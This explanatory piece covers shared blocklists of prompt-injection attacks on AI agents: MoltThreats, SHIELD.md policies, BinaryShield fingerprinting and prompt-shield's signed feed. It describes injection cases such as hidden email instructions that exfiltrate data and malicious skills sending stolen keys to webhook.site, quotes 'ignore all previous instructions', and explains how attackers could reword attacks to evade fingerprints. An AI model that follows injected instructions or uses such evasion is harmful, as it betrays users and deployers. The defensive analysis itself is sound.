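# Governing Shared Blocklists of Attacks on AI Agents

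## What a shared attack blocklist is and how it can fail

A shared attack blocklist is a collection of known attacks that many organisations use to protect their systems. One organisation reports an attack, a maintainer adds it to the list, and all subscribers can then stop the same attack the first time they encounter it. Email providers have pooled lists of spam senders since the late 1990s, and antivirus companies have long exchanged samples of malicious software. Security researchers are now proposing and building similar lists for AI agents. A maintained list of these attacks is a registry, and each item in it is an entry.

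A shared blocklist is both useful and dangerous because a single decision takes effect for every subscriber. A correct entry protects even subscribers that have never encountered the attack, but a mistaken entry blocks a harmless website, tool or message for all of them.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, but acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. An agent's deployer is the organisation or person that runs it, such as a bank with a customer-service agent or a freelancer whose agent sorts email.

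*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. A language model receives instructions from the developer and the user, picks a tool and fills in the details of the call. The tool runs, and its result is added to the text the model uses to decide on the next call. Trusted instructions and untrusted results therefore end up in one continuous text. Separators mark the source of each part, but nothing forces the model to give the parts different authority, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction from the user.

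Prompt injection exploits that gap. The attacker places text where an AI system will read it, worded so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions. The recipient's email agent opens it while tidying the inbox, collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the sender. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real flaw, EchoLeak, from mid-2025. Specially written emails could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

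Deployers have no complete defence. None of the eight defences Wang and colleagues tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Those that checked the agent's actions could triple the running cost, or refused so early that complex tasks failed. Text filters cost little to run but failed against more sophisticated attacks. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that injection through documents and other outside data is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. If so, deployers need a continuing supply of information about current attacks.

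### Why deployers would pool reports

A deployer sees only the attacks that reach its own agents, and teams within one company may not see all of those. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a way to match attack text across services. It argues that AI services detect attacks separately, that response teams lack a common picture, and that sharing across services would speed up patching. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends sharing across the whole industry, through an information-sharing centre set up by the US Department of Homeland Security. Each AI company would learn of attack patterns that others had already met.

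Sharing a blocklist helps only if attackers reuse attacks, and on the public web they do. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They grouped the injections by wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the cases. A fairly short blocklist would therefore have covered nearly all the injections they found.

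The figure makes the case for a registry look stronger than it is, though. Another 144 templates appeared only once, and no list can protect the first victim of a new attack. Much of the repeated text was also crude or came from site owners defending themselves. About 4,100 of the injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, while only 13 tried to steal data. An attacker who writes one email for one target leaves much less for others to recognise. Google ran a similar search and also found little sophistication, but it counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

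### From report to removal

An entry passes through six steps. Take a deployer whose agent meets a hidden instruction on a site that offers free invoice templates.

1. Report. The deployer, or the agent itself, describes the attack to the registry. A report to MoltThreats, an existing public feed for agents, includes a category, a severity and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its page on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, warns reporters that it rejects vague recommendations such as "be careful".
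2. Check. The maintainer finds out whether the report is true. Does the page contain the instruction? Has anyone else seen it? Is the site on the allowlist, the list of items known to be harmless or essential?
3. Listing. The maintainer writes the entry and decides how much it covers: one page, the whole site, or the wording wherever it appears.
4. Distribution. The registry sends out a feed, a stream of new entries and withdrawals. Alternatively, subscribers ask about one item at a time, as mail servers do when they query a DNSBL, an email blocklist that answers through the domain name system.
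5. Enforcement. The subscriber's software compares what the agent is about to read or do with the entries, and acts on a match.
6. Removal, or delisting. The site's owner cleans the page and appeals, the entry expires, or the maintainer notices a mistake. The site stays blocked wherever a subscriber still uses an old copy of the list.

Nova Hunting's *shield.md*, a specification for agents that use such a feed, gives every entry an expiry date and a field that shows whether it has been revoked. Agents must ignore entries that have expired or been revoked.

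### Source entries and content entries

A source entry names where attacks come from, such as an address, a domain or the publisher of a tool. A content entry describes the attack itself. It may be a text pattern or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a text or file so that software can detect copies or near copies.

Whether source entries or content entries work better depends on how an attack spreads, and the counts from Khodayari and colleagues include both extremes. One template, an order to tell a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so two source entries would have stopped it. Another, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts with about one page each. Stopping it would have taken 1,018 source entries but only one content entry.

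Source entries and content entries also fail in different ways. In the broad web crawl, outside contributors such as people posting job advertisements had placed 2,124 injections on 25 hosts. A source entry for one of those hosts would block every honest advertiser on it. Content entries can match harmless pages that quote attacks, such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm slightly under half of 31,206 text matches as real injections. When Google ran a naive search for injections, most hits were harmless, and many of those were in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles.

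### Log, ask a person, or block

Nova Hunting allows three responses to a match. The agent can log the match and carry on, ask a person a yes-or-no question and wait, or block the action and stop. If several entries match, the strictest response applies.

Blocking leaves the least room to recover from a mistake. In *PIDS-Bench*, a set of tests for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas an input blocked at the gateway never reaches the model. A middle option is to ask a person for approval, which takes up their attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, leaving only an illusion of oversight.

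### Four failures

Older blocklists for email, malware and phishing give reason to expect four kinds of failure in a registry for AI agents.

- Poisoning: someone submits false or misleading reports so that the registry lists something harmless or misses something harmful. A shop owner opens thirty accounts and reports a competitor's website from each of them. (One party posing as many independent reporters is a Sybil attack.)
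- False positives: an entry blocks or flags a harmless item. An entry for "ignore all previous instructions" keeps an agent from opening a security newsletter that quotes the phrase.
- Capture: a party that gains from the registry's decisions controls them. The company that pays for the registry makes sure that a rival's browser extension stays listed.
- Leakage: attackers get hold of the list. One of them subscribes under a false name, reads the entry for an attack and rewords the attack until it no longer matches.

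The remedies can conflict. Publishing every entry helps the owner of a wrongly listed site find out and appeal, but it helps attackers just as much. The list is also hard to keep secret when it is in the agent's working text. Nova Hunting warns that the model may summarise or leak the threat logic it has loaded.

### How many alarms are real

False positives occur even when no one is trying to cause them, and a deployer can estimate roughly how many to expect. For example, a deployer's agents might read 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. A rule from the registry might catch 99% of the attacks and wrongly match 0.1% of the harmless inputs.

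| | Inputs a day | Rule matches | Rule does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The rule raises about 1,099 alarms, of which 99, or 9%, are real. Harmless inputs outnumber attacks by ten thousand to one, so the 0.1% that the rule wrongly matches still outnumber all the attacks. Even if the rule caught all 100 attacks, only 9% of its alarms would be real. To make about half the alarms real, the maintainer would have to cut the wrong matches tenfold, to 0.01% of harmless inputs. If 200 deployers of this size enforce the same rule, it would wrongly match about 200,000 harmless inputs a day.

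The argument is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does. Staff trust is part of the reason, since studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

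Current injection detectors have the same problem. Shire and Kim trained two that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. They calculated that with 999 harmless inputs for every attack, which makes attacks ten times as common as in the example above, only 7.0% of one detector's alarms would be real, and 3.8% of the other's. These detectors generalise from training examples, so the results are little evidence about a source entry that names one malicious domain and matches nothing else, but broad content entries could have the same problem.

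False positives would hurt some deployers more than others. The better of the two detectors flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts with security-related content from public collections. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure does not predict everyday error rates, but a security company's agents read such text all day.

### When to block

Acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even if only 9% of its alerts are correct. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate, which is rational if the bank would lose enough money to fraud. The losses to weigh can include time as well as money.

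Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the rule for the simple case in which correct decisions cost nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that a matched input is an attack, $C_{fp}$ the cost of a wrong block and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a missed attack. Blocking is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$. Letting the input through is a mistake with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

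$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} < p\,C_{miss}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{miss}}$$

Suppose one deployer runs a research agent that skims web pages. Wrongly blocking a page does 1 unit of harm and missing an attack does 20, so the threshold for blocking is 1/21, or about 5%. A second deployer's agent takes customers' orders. A wrong block loses a sale and does 50 units of harm, while a missed attack again does 20, so the threshold is 50/70, or about 71%. Alarms from the rule in the table are right 9% of the time, so the first deployer should block the inputs it flags. The second should let them through, because blocking would do an average of 45.5 units of harm per alarm and letting them through only 1.8.

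Asking a person makes sense when the question costs less than either alternative. For the second deployer, it must cost less than 1.8. That threshold assumes the person always answers correctly, which is not a safe assumption with 1,099 questions a day.

Both the costs and the probability that an alarm is real vary between deployers. If attackers sent the second deployer 1,000 attacks a day instead of 100, about half of the same rule's alarms would be real. The second deployer should still not block at that rate, but the first would have an overwhelming case for blocking.

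An entry's confidence score is not enough for a deployer to decide how to act on it. Nova Hunting sets the same cut-off for everyone. At 0.85 or above, the agent takes the entry's recommended action. Below 0.85, it asks a person, unless the entry is critical and calls for a block. But on the scale that ClawHub shows for MoltThreats reports, 0.9 or more means that the reporter observed the attack directly. A reporter can be certain of having seen an attack and still submit a pattern that mostly matches harmless text. Deployers should act differently on the same entry if false alarms and missed attacks harm them to different degrees. To do so, they need an estimate of how often the entry's matches are real attacks, which neither the reporter's confidence nor an instruction to block provides.

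## MoltThreats: a public feed that AI agents report to and act on

PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* is an early working example of such a registry. AI agents submit reports of attacks, human maintainers decide which to publish, and other agents download the published entries and act on them. PromptIntel is a platform where contributors collect malicious prompts. Filigran, which makes threat-intelligence software, offers a connector that imports these prompts. The ClawHub record for *MoltThreats* (2026) lists Thomas Roccia as the owner.

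Agents install MoltThreats as a skill, a bundle of written instructions (sometimes with code) for a particular task. ClawHub is the marketplace for skills that run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. An agent follows the instructions in the skills it installs, so a skill can spread an attack as easily as a defence.

Many have done so. For *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 came from a single campaign and typically told users to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February 2026, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones to 824. Some of the newer ones posed as security scanners. Koi sells protection against malicious skills, but it published the names of the first 341, so others could check the finding.

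One of the 341, a weather skill named rankaj, read the file where an OpenClaw agent keeps its keys and sent the contents to an address on webhook.site. Developers use that service for testing because it gives anyone a web address and displays whatever arrives there. PromptIntel's sample report describes a weather tool that sends stolen keys to the same address, so this case is convenient for trying out PromptIntel's rules.

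### What an agent reports, and who checks it

A person first creates an account and generates a key that identifies the agent. The agent may then draft reports, but its user must approve each one before it goes out. Besides the category, severity and confidence score, a report contains a title, a description and a list of indicators such as domains or file hashes. It also contains a recommendation, a one-line rule for other agents to carry out. The rule for the weather tool begins with "BLOCK:" and gives the conditions for blocking.

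PromptIntel accepts 5 reports an hour and 20 a day. Reports then go through several checks:

- PromptIntel merges reports that have the same fingerprint.
- Several agents must have observed the same behaviour.
- PromptIntel considers the confidence scores and how the reports are spread over time.
- Human maintainers verify the report before they publish it.

Agents never receive raw reports, so a false report from a single source should not reach them, and thirty identical reports within ten minutes should look suspicious. However, PromptIntel doesn't specify a minimum number of observers or a minimum spread. An attack on a single company may have only one observer, and requiring several would keep it off the feed however well the victim documented it.

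It is also unclear how the first check works. In MoltThreats a fingerprint is a version 4 UUID, an identifier normally made of random digits. Two agents that report the same attack would produce different fingerprints unless one copied the other's. PromptIntel asks that fingerprints represent patterns of behaviour, but a random number can't do that, so somebody presumably has to match the reports by reading them.

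The report limits do little to stop the shop owner who attacks a competitor from thirty accounts. PromptIntel allows five agent registrations an hour from one internet address, so the owner could register all thirty in about five hours. Each account needs to file only one report, and the owner can space the reports over a week. There may be few honest reporters to counter them. By June 2026 ClawHub had counted 3,085 downloads of the skill but only eight installations. Agents can use the feed without installing the skill from ClawHub, so the number of participants may be higher. If it is close to eight, the shop owner's accounts would outnumber everyone else's.

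### How an entry becomes a rule

About every 48 hours, the agent downloads the feed and copies the active entries into a table at the bottom of SHIELD.md, a text file on its machine. The rest of the file contains instructions for using the table. Before the agent installs or runs a skill, calls a tool, contacts a server or reads a secret, it must write a short decision that names any matching entry and the action to take.

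Nova Hunting limits the table to 25 active threats to avoid filling the model's working text. If there are more, the agent should prefer entries that call for a block and have critical or high severity. One entry can list several skill names, so 25 entries can cover more than 25 malicious skills. But the limit also gives reporters a reason to exaggerate, because marking a false entry as critical improves its chance of a place in the table, perhaps displacing a real threat.

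The rules can match skill names, domains, the beginnings of web addresses and file paths. The documented syntax has no condition for a prompt's wording, which is surprising in a feed from a platform for malicious prompts. An agent can fall back on exact strings in an entry's title or description, but there is no proper way to write content entries that would catch a reused injection.

SHIELD.md works only if the model follows it. Nova Hunting acknowledges that the model can ignore the policy and that a prompt injection can try to override it, and it describes SHIELD.md as early guardrails, "not as a security boundary". An agent that is working normally will probably follow a false entry, but it may ignore a true one once an attacker has begun to steer it. The file also has no effect on programs that run outside the model's session. In the campaign that Koi found, Mac users pasted a command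 into their own terminal, where no agent would have consulted SHIELD.md. Nova Hunting plans a later version in which software outside the model enforces the rules.

### Testing the rules with a false report

Suppose the shop owner's report gets through review and the feed now lists the competitor's domain for agents to block. The confidence score is meant to limit the damage, but the reporter supplies it, so the shop owner can enter 0.95. PromptIntel considers the score during review but gives no method for calculating a better one.

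Even an honest low score doesn't always help. Applied literally, the threshold has these results:

| What the entry calls for | Confidence 0.85 or higher | Confidence below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Block, critical severity | Block | Block |
| Block, lower severity | Block | Ask a person |
| Ask a person | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| Log | Log | Ask a person |

A critical block takes effect at any confidence level, though this kind of entry does the most harm if it is false. The exception makes sense for a theft in progress, when waiting for better evidence could increase the losses. But the reporter also chooses the severity, so anyone can avoid the confidence threshold by picking "critical". The last row is also odd, because an agent silently logs a match with a well-supported entry but interrupts its user over a doubtful one.

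Even a truthful report can lead to a rule that blocks legitimate activity. One of PromptIntel's example rules blocks every outbound request to webhook.site. That would have stopped rankaj, but it would also stop a developer's agent from using the service to test an ordinary program. The syntax also allows a rule that blocks only the address rankaj used. Such a rule would have caused almost no false positives, but the thief can get a new webhook.site address in moments. A company whose agents never use the service loses nothing by blocking all of it, while a software firm might prefer to be asked first.

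The rule in PromptIntel's sample report is meant to be narrower. It blocks a skill if the skill's name contains "get-weather" AND the skill sends a request to webhook.site. But OR is the only operator in the documented syntax. An agent might discard the rule and fail to block the theft. It might treat AND as OR, and block every skill with "get-weather" in its name as well as every request to webhook.site. Or it might read AND as ordinary English and apply the rule as the reporter intended. Because a language model does the matching, different agents could apply the same entry differently.

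The missing AND matters because each condition added with OR makes a rule broader. PromptIntel gives four short example recommendations, and the only one that fits the documented syntax blocks all of webhook.site.

One user's policy file, *shield-v0.md*, last updated on 13 March 2026, has both problems. It includes a rule with AND. It also blocks all requests to webhook.site, pipedream.com and ngrok.io, which developers use for legitimate work, and requires approval whenever a skill's name contains "helper" or "utils". The user drew on MoltThreats and two other sources, so these rules may not have come from the feed.

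### How long a withdrawn entry stays in force

If the maintainers discover their mistake and mark the competitor's entry as revoked, an agent that synced one minute earlier won't receive the change for almost 48 hours. If revocations happen at random times between syncs, the average delay is 24 hours. A session that is already running could keep using the entry for longer if the old table remains in the model's working text.

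Each missed sync adds another two days. An agent that has lost access to the feed, perhaps because its key no longer works, never receives the withdrawal and keeps blocking the competitor until the entry expires. The expiry date is therefore the only firm limit on how long the block can last. All ten entries in *shield-v0.md* expire on 31 December 2026, 293 days after the file's last update.

Shortening the normal delay would be easy. PromptIntel allows each key 1,000 requests an hour, and an agent syncing hourly would need only 24 a day. Hourly syncing would cut the longest delay after a withdrawal from two days to one hour, and new entries would arrive sooner. Entries would still need short expiry dates for agents that lose access.

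### What human review can catch

A careful maintainer can stop much of this before publication. If the competitor's site contains no hidden instruction, the maintainer can reject the report, no matter how many accounts sent it. The maintainer can also narrow a rule for all of webhook.site to one address, and rewrite a recommendation that uses AND.

Checking that an attack exists doesn't protect against a reporter who planted it. The shop owner could post a customer review containing a prompt injection on the competitor's site, and then report the site. The maintainer would visit the page and find exactly what the report describes. The right response would be to list only that page for a short time, but the maintainer would have to consider how broad the entry should be as well as whether the attack exists.

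Maintainers also can't see the harmless traffic of the agents that use the feed. They may know that developers use webhook.site, but not how many subscribers would lose something they need if it were blocked. Their review before publication also can't make a model apply a rule correctly or remove an old entry from a machine that has stopped syncing. Nor does review protect against capture, because the reviewers may be the ones who are biased. PromptIntel's instructions don't mention an outside check on the maintainers or a way for the owner of a listed site or skill to appeal.

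PromptIntel sensibly advises subscribers to log matches first, then ask for approval, and block only after that, while keeping the ability to override the feed. A deployer that followed this advice would probably notice the block on webhook.site while matches were still only being logged.

### Benign or suspicious?

In spring 2026, the MoltThreats skill's page on the ClawHub marketplace showed two conflicting security ratings. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, rated the skill benign, but OpenClaw's own scanner rated it suspicious, with medium confidence.

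VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner checked for different things. The skill passed the VirusTotal audit, which ClawHub dates to 12 May 2026, because its instructions matched its stated purpose and showed no sign of data theft or hidden code. OpenClaw's scanner found that the skill needed a secret key, although its marketplace entry declared none. The skill's text also prohibited the model from starting it unprompted, while the marketplace setting permitted this. The scanner advised users to consider whether to let an outside feed stop so much of their agent's work, and to have an override ready for false positives.

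A later audit on ClawHub used SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. It produced five findings of medium severity, although all 66 antivirus engines had passed the skill. One was that the skill declares no autonomous actions but includes instructions for the agent to sync and apply new rules by itself after the user's initial consent. Another was that it instructs the agent to edit the core files that govern its behaviour. The most practical finding was that the function that updates SHIELD.md overwrites everything below the heading of the threat table. A deployer that wrote its own exceptions there would lose them at the next sync.

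None of this suggests that MoltThreats is malicious, and "suspicious" is a common verdict on ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) examined the marketplace's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. ClawHub had rated 25,504 of them suspicious and only 206 malicious. The malicious count is far below Koi's from February, but the two counts used different criteria, and OpenClaw reports that by the later count ClawHub had begun to ban publishers of skills that VirusTotal flagged.

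Scanners commonly disagree too. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a scanner that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The verdicts come from an automated review, almost always by the same language model, so the study measures how often the scanners agree but can't establish which is right.

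Its figures are still a reason not to require two scanners to agree before a registry lists a skill. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150, the pattern scanner 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag. That makes 190 flags on 156 skills, so at most 34 skills had more than one, and a two-scanner rule would have missed at least 172 of the 206. Agreement is good evidence when scanners are independent and check for the same thing, but these mostly check for different things.

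### Two catalogues that demand evidence

MoltThreats encourages reporters to include a sample of the attack but doesn't require one. Two other public catalogues of threats to agents set a higher standard of evidence.

Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) requires a curator to retrieve at least one source and copy a sentence from it that confirms what happened. Suitable sources include vendor advisories, researchers' accounts, court filings and news reports. The registry, hosted by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, quarantines anything it can't verify. It also records whether someone was harmed or a researcher only showed that harm was possible. Curators merge duplicates by hand, and submitters needn't worry about sending them.

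On MoltThreats, thirty accounts would not help the shop owner without a published source about the competitor, though the shop owner could write a blog post and submit that. A quotation shows only that a source made a claim, so the curator still has to judge whether the claim is true. Requiring a published source does at least let outsiders read the evidence and challenge it.

AVE, the catalogue in *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* (Bawbel Security Research Team, 2026), requires at least one real occurrence or a working proof of concept for each record. By May 2026 it had 45 records, each for a class of attack such as impersonating a tool server. AVE's standard would not be enough for a source entry, because a proof of concept is good evidence that a class of attack is possible but no evidence that a particular shop's website carried out such an attack.

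AVE's severity scoring would be more useful to MoltThreats. Submitters must score ten factors, such as whether the agent acts without approval or keeps a memory between sessions, and give a reason for each score. AVE adds up the ten scores, averages the total with a conventional severity score, and multiplies the result by two adjustment factors. In its sample record, the two numbers averaged are 7.5 and 8.5 and both adjustment factors are 1, so the severity is 8.0 out of 10. None of AVE's 45 classes reaches 9.0, the minimum for "critical". AVE rates data theft through stolen credentials at 6.8, or medium, whereas PromptIntel's sample report rates key theft by a weather tool as critical. In MoltThreats, a critical label is enough to bypass the confidence threshold.

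Neither catalogue could replace the feed, because an agent about to contact a server needs to know about that server, while Agent Incident Registry describes past events and AVE describes kinds of attack. Other agents also remain exposed while evidence is being gathered. But a feed could publish an entry quickly as a warning and allow it to be used for blocking only after a maintainer had retrieved the evidence.

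It is hard to judge how well any of the three works in practice. The only usage figures available are ClawHub's counts for the MoltThreats skill. None of the three appears to have published an error rate. There also seem to be no public disputes over entries, but that may only mean that few people use them. The one clear mistake is a clerical error in AVE's summary, which gives three high-severity records and two low-severity ones, while the list below it has four high and one low.

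## BinaryShield and prompt-shield: matching attack text across organisations

MoltThreats can list a domain or a skill, but it has no proper way to list the wording of an attack. Two other projects share wording. *BinaryShield*, which three Microsoft researchers published in September 2025, turns an attack into a string of bits that other services can compare with their own records. prompt-shield, an open-source detector by the independent researcher Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, comes with a digitally signed feed of readable text patterns.

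Attack text is harder to blocklist than a domain because an attacker can reword a sentence more easily than get a new domain. The text may also contain personal data, especially if a detector has flagged a customer's harmless message by mistake, and privacy rules may then stop the deployer from sharing it. Text matching can also flag a security lesson that quotes an injection, since the lesson contains the injection's exact words. Blocking a domain avoids this problem because an agent can read about the domain without contacting it.

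### From a suspicious prompt to a fingerprint

Suppose a company runs one AI assistant for businesses and another for consumers, and privacy rules keep their logs apart. When the business assistant's detector flags a prompt, BinaryShield processes it in four steps before anything leaves that service.

1. Redaction. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. A request to move money out of John Smith's account keeps its structure but loses the name.
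2. Embedding. A language model converts the redacted text into a long list of numbers (768 in one test) that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so rewording a prompt usually changes them only a little.
3. Reduction to bits. Each positive number becomes a 1 and every other number a 0. The fingerprint is now only 96 bytes long. It no longer contains the sizes of the numbers, which could help someone reconstruct the text.
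4. Noise. BinaryShield flips some of the bits at random.

The noise comes from randomised response, a technique from the 1960s for asking embarrassing questions in surveys. If chance makes some people give the opposite of their true answer, no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. In BinaryShield, each bit keeps its true value with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+1}$$

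where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. At $\alpha = 2$, the setting in the main tests, $p$ is about 0.88, so about 92 of the 768 bits flip.

The business assistant sends the fingerprint to the consumer assistant, which has fingerprinted its own logged prompts in the same way. To compare two fingerprints, the consumer assistant counts the positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance). For example, 10110 and 10011 differ at two positions, so their distance is 2. Two prompts match if the distance is at or below a set threshold, and the consumer assistant reports back only the number of matches.

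Because both fingerprints contain noise, they differ even when the text is identical. At $\alpha = 2$, each bit differs with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 21%, so the fingerprints differ in about 161 bits. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, half of the total, so a useful threshold has to lie between 161 and 384.

### How accurate the matches are

The researchers took real attack prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either replace between 1 and 20 words of each prompt with synonyms or paraphrase the whole prompt. The test set contained equal numbers of pairs that should match (an attack and its rewording) and pairs that should not (two unrelated harmless prompts). The main baseline was SimHash, an older fingerprint that depends on a text's words more than on its meaning.

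BinaryShield and SimHash were both nearly perfect with up to ten words replaced. In the ten-word test, BinaryShield wrongly matched 4 harmless pairs at a threshold of 276 bits, while SimHash wrongly matched 8 and missed 40 attacks. With twenty words replaced, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. The gap was wider on full paraphrases, where BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

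A score of 0.94 still allows many false matches. BinaryShield recognised 95% of the paraphrased attacks, and 92% of its matches were correct. For every 100 attack pairs and 100 harmless pairs, that means 95 correct matches and about 8 wrong ones. This 8% false match rate is far above the 4 pairs in the ten-word test, probably because catching paraphrases required a looser threshold. A larger share of matches would be wrong in a live registry, because attacks are rarer there and software compares each input with every entry.

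The researchers also hid the attacks among as many as 100,000 logged prompts, most of them from real chats, and searched for them by fingerprint. In the largest log, the right prompt came first in 79.2% of searches and among the first five in 92.9%. Full embeddings without privacy protection reached 85.3% and 96.5%, but took 38 times as long. This is good evidence that an analyst could use BinaryShield to look for related attacks in old logs. It provides little evidence about automatic blocking, because a search always returns a closest prompt, even if nothing in the log is related.

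All the prompts were in English, one model wrote the rewordings, and the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data they tested on. No one was trying to evade the fingerprint. BinaryShield could also share details such as the tools the attacked assistant used, which might rule out some false matches, but the researchers had no public data to test this.

### The price of privacy

More noise makes a fingerprint reveal less and match worse. In a log of 50,000 prompts, the searches gave these results:

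| $\alpha$ | Bits flipped | Right prompt first | Right prompt in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% | 90% |
| Full embeddings, no noise | 0% | 86% | 97% |

For sharing within one organisation, the researchers suggest a setting between 2 and 2.5, which gives nearly the best accuracy. The privacy at that level is weaker than it may seem, because the formula limits what each bit reveals, and all 768 bits together reveal much more. Someone who suspects that a fingerprint came from a particular text can compute that text's fingerprint without noise and compare the two. The fingerprints will differ in about 92 bits if the guess is right, and usually in many more if it is wrong.

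Repeated reports of the same text further weaken the protection that noise provides. If eleven services reported the same text, each with fresh noise, taking the majority value of each bit would recover the original fingerprint with less than one wrong bit on average. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct an unknown prompt from its fingerprint. Until someone does, names and account numbers are protected mainly by the redaction step, which can miss some.

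### When reporters don't trust each other

BinaryShield connects separate services within one company. The paper also describes two companies that share fingerprints, but both are customers of a single cloud provider that would run the system for them. In both cases, the attacker never sees a fingerprint and can't submit one.

A registry open to many companies would lose both protections. An attacker could subscribe, run the same embedding software privately and reword an attack until its fingerprint fell outside the threshold, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. A dishonest reporter could submit the fingerprint of a competitor's product description and call it an attack. A MoltThreats maintainer can visit the page named in a false report, but a maintainer who receives only a 768-bit fingerprint can't read the text it came from.

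Requiring reporters to send the text along with the fingerprint would help, but it wouldn't be enough. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI services that store answers and reuse them for similar questions. They found that any code that gives similar texts similar values is vulnerable to deliberately constructed false matches. A reporter might therefore write a text that a maintainer would recognise as an attack but that also matches an unrelated, harmless text. The maintainer would have to read each new entry and test it against a large collection of harmless texts.

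One hidden sentence may barely change the fingerprint of a long web page, so a blocklist entry made from the whole page could still match the page after its owner removes the injection. Fingerprinting short passages would work better, but it would require many more comparisons per page and create more chances of a false match.

### prompt-shield's signed feed

prompt-shield's feed contains no fingerprints. Munirathinam (2026), in *I built the first OSS federated threat-intel feed for LLM prompt injection*, describes 56 readable patterns, each with a severity, a source and the date of the first sighting. In July 2026 the feed had one or two confirmed subscribers.

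*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), an April paper whose July revision added the feed, describes how releases are signed. Munirathinam alone signs each one, using a private key kept off the network. The matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, is built into the prompt-shield software. A subscriber's client uses it to check the signature on each download. If even one character has changed, the check fails and the client keeps its last valid copy. If the check succeeds, the client adds the patterns to its own rules.

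This protects subscribers if someone tampers with the file in transit. It may not protect them from an old file, because the old signature remains valid and Munirathinam doesn't describe a check on the file's age. Without such a check, whoever controlled the delivery network could keep serving last month's feed, and subscribers would miss every new entry and withdrawal.

A signature proves who published an entry, but not that the entry is correct. If the shop owner persuaded Munirathinam to list a sentence from the competitor's home page, every client would verify the signature and start flagging that page.

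A thief with the private key couldn't use it to let other attacks through, because entries can flag additional text but can't switch off prompt-shield's existing detectors. Munirathinam expects such a theft to cause only some false positives for a few hours, which seems too optimistic. A single pattern can match almost any text, and an agent that blocks every match would stop working. Replacing the key would also take longer than a few hours, because the new public key arrives with a new version of the software. Until a subscriber upgrades, the client still accepts the thief's entries. Munirathinam acknowledges that key theft and the dependence on one maintainer are unsolved problems.

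Raucle's *Sigstore for AI Threats* (2026) announces a signed feed with 12 patterns, although Munirathinam knew of no other signed feed for this purpose. Each entry is signed, and so is the whole feed. Subscribers choose which publishers to trust and store one public key for each. A publisher can revoke only its own entries, so a rival who stole one publisher's key couldn't revoke another publisher's entries. Subscribers must judge for themselves whether a publisher is reliable. Raucle also has no public log of changes yet, so a publisher could withdraw an entry without anyone noticing.

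### Working through a match threshold

One of prompt-shield's detectors compares the words of an input with 187 attack phrases stored in the software. An identical word adds 3 points and a listed synonym adds 2, while an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1. The detector finds the best-matching stretch of text, divides its score by the score of a perfect match, and flags the input if the result is above 0.6.

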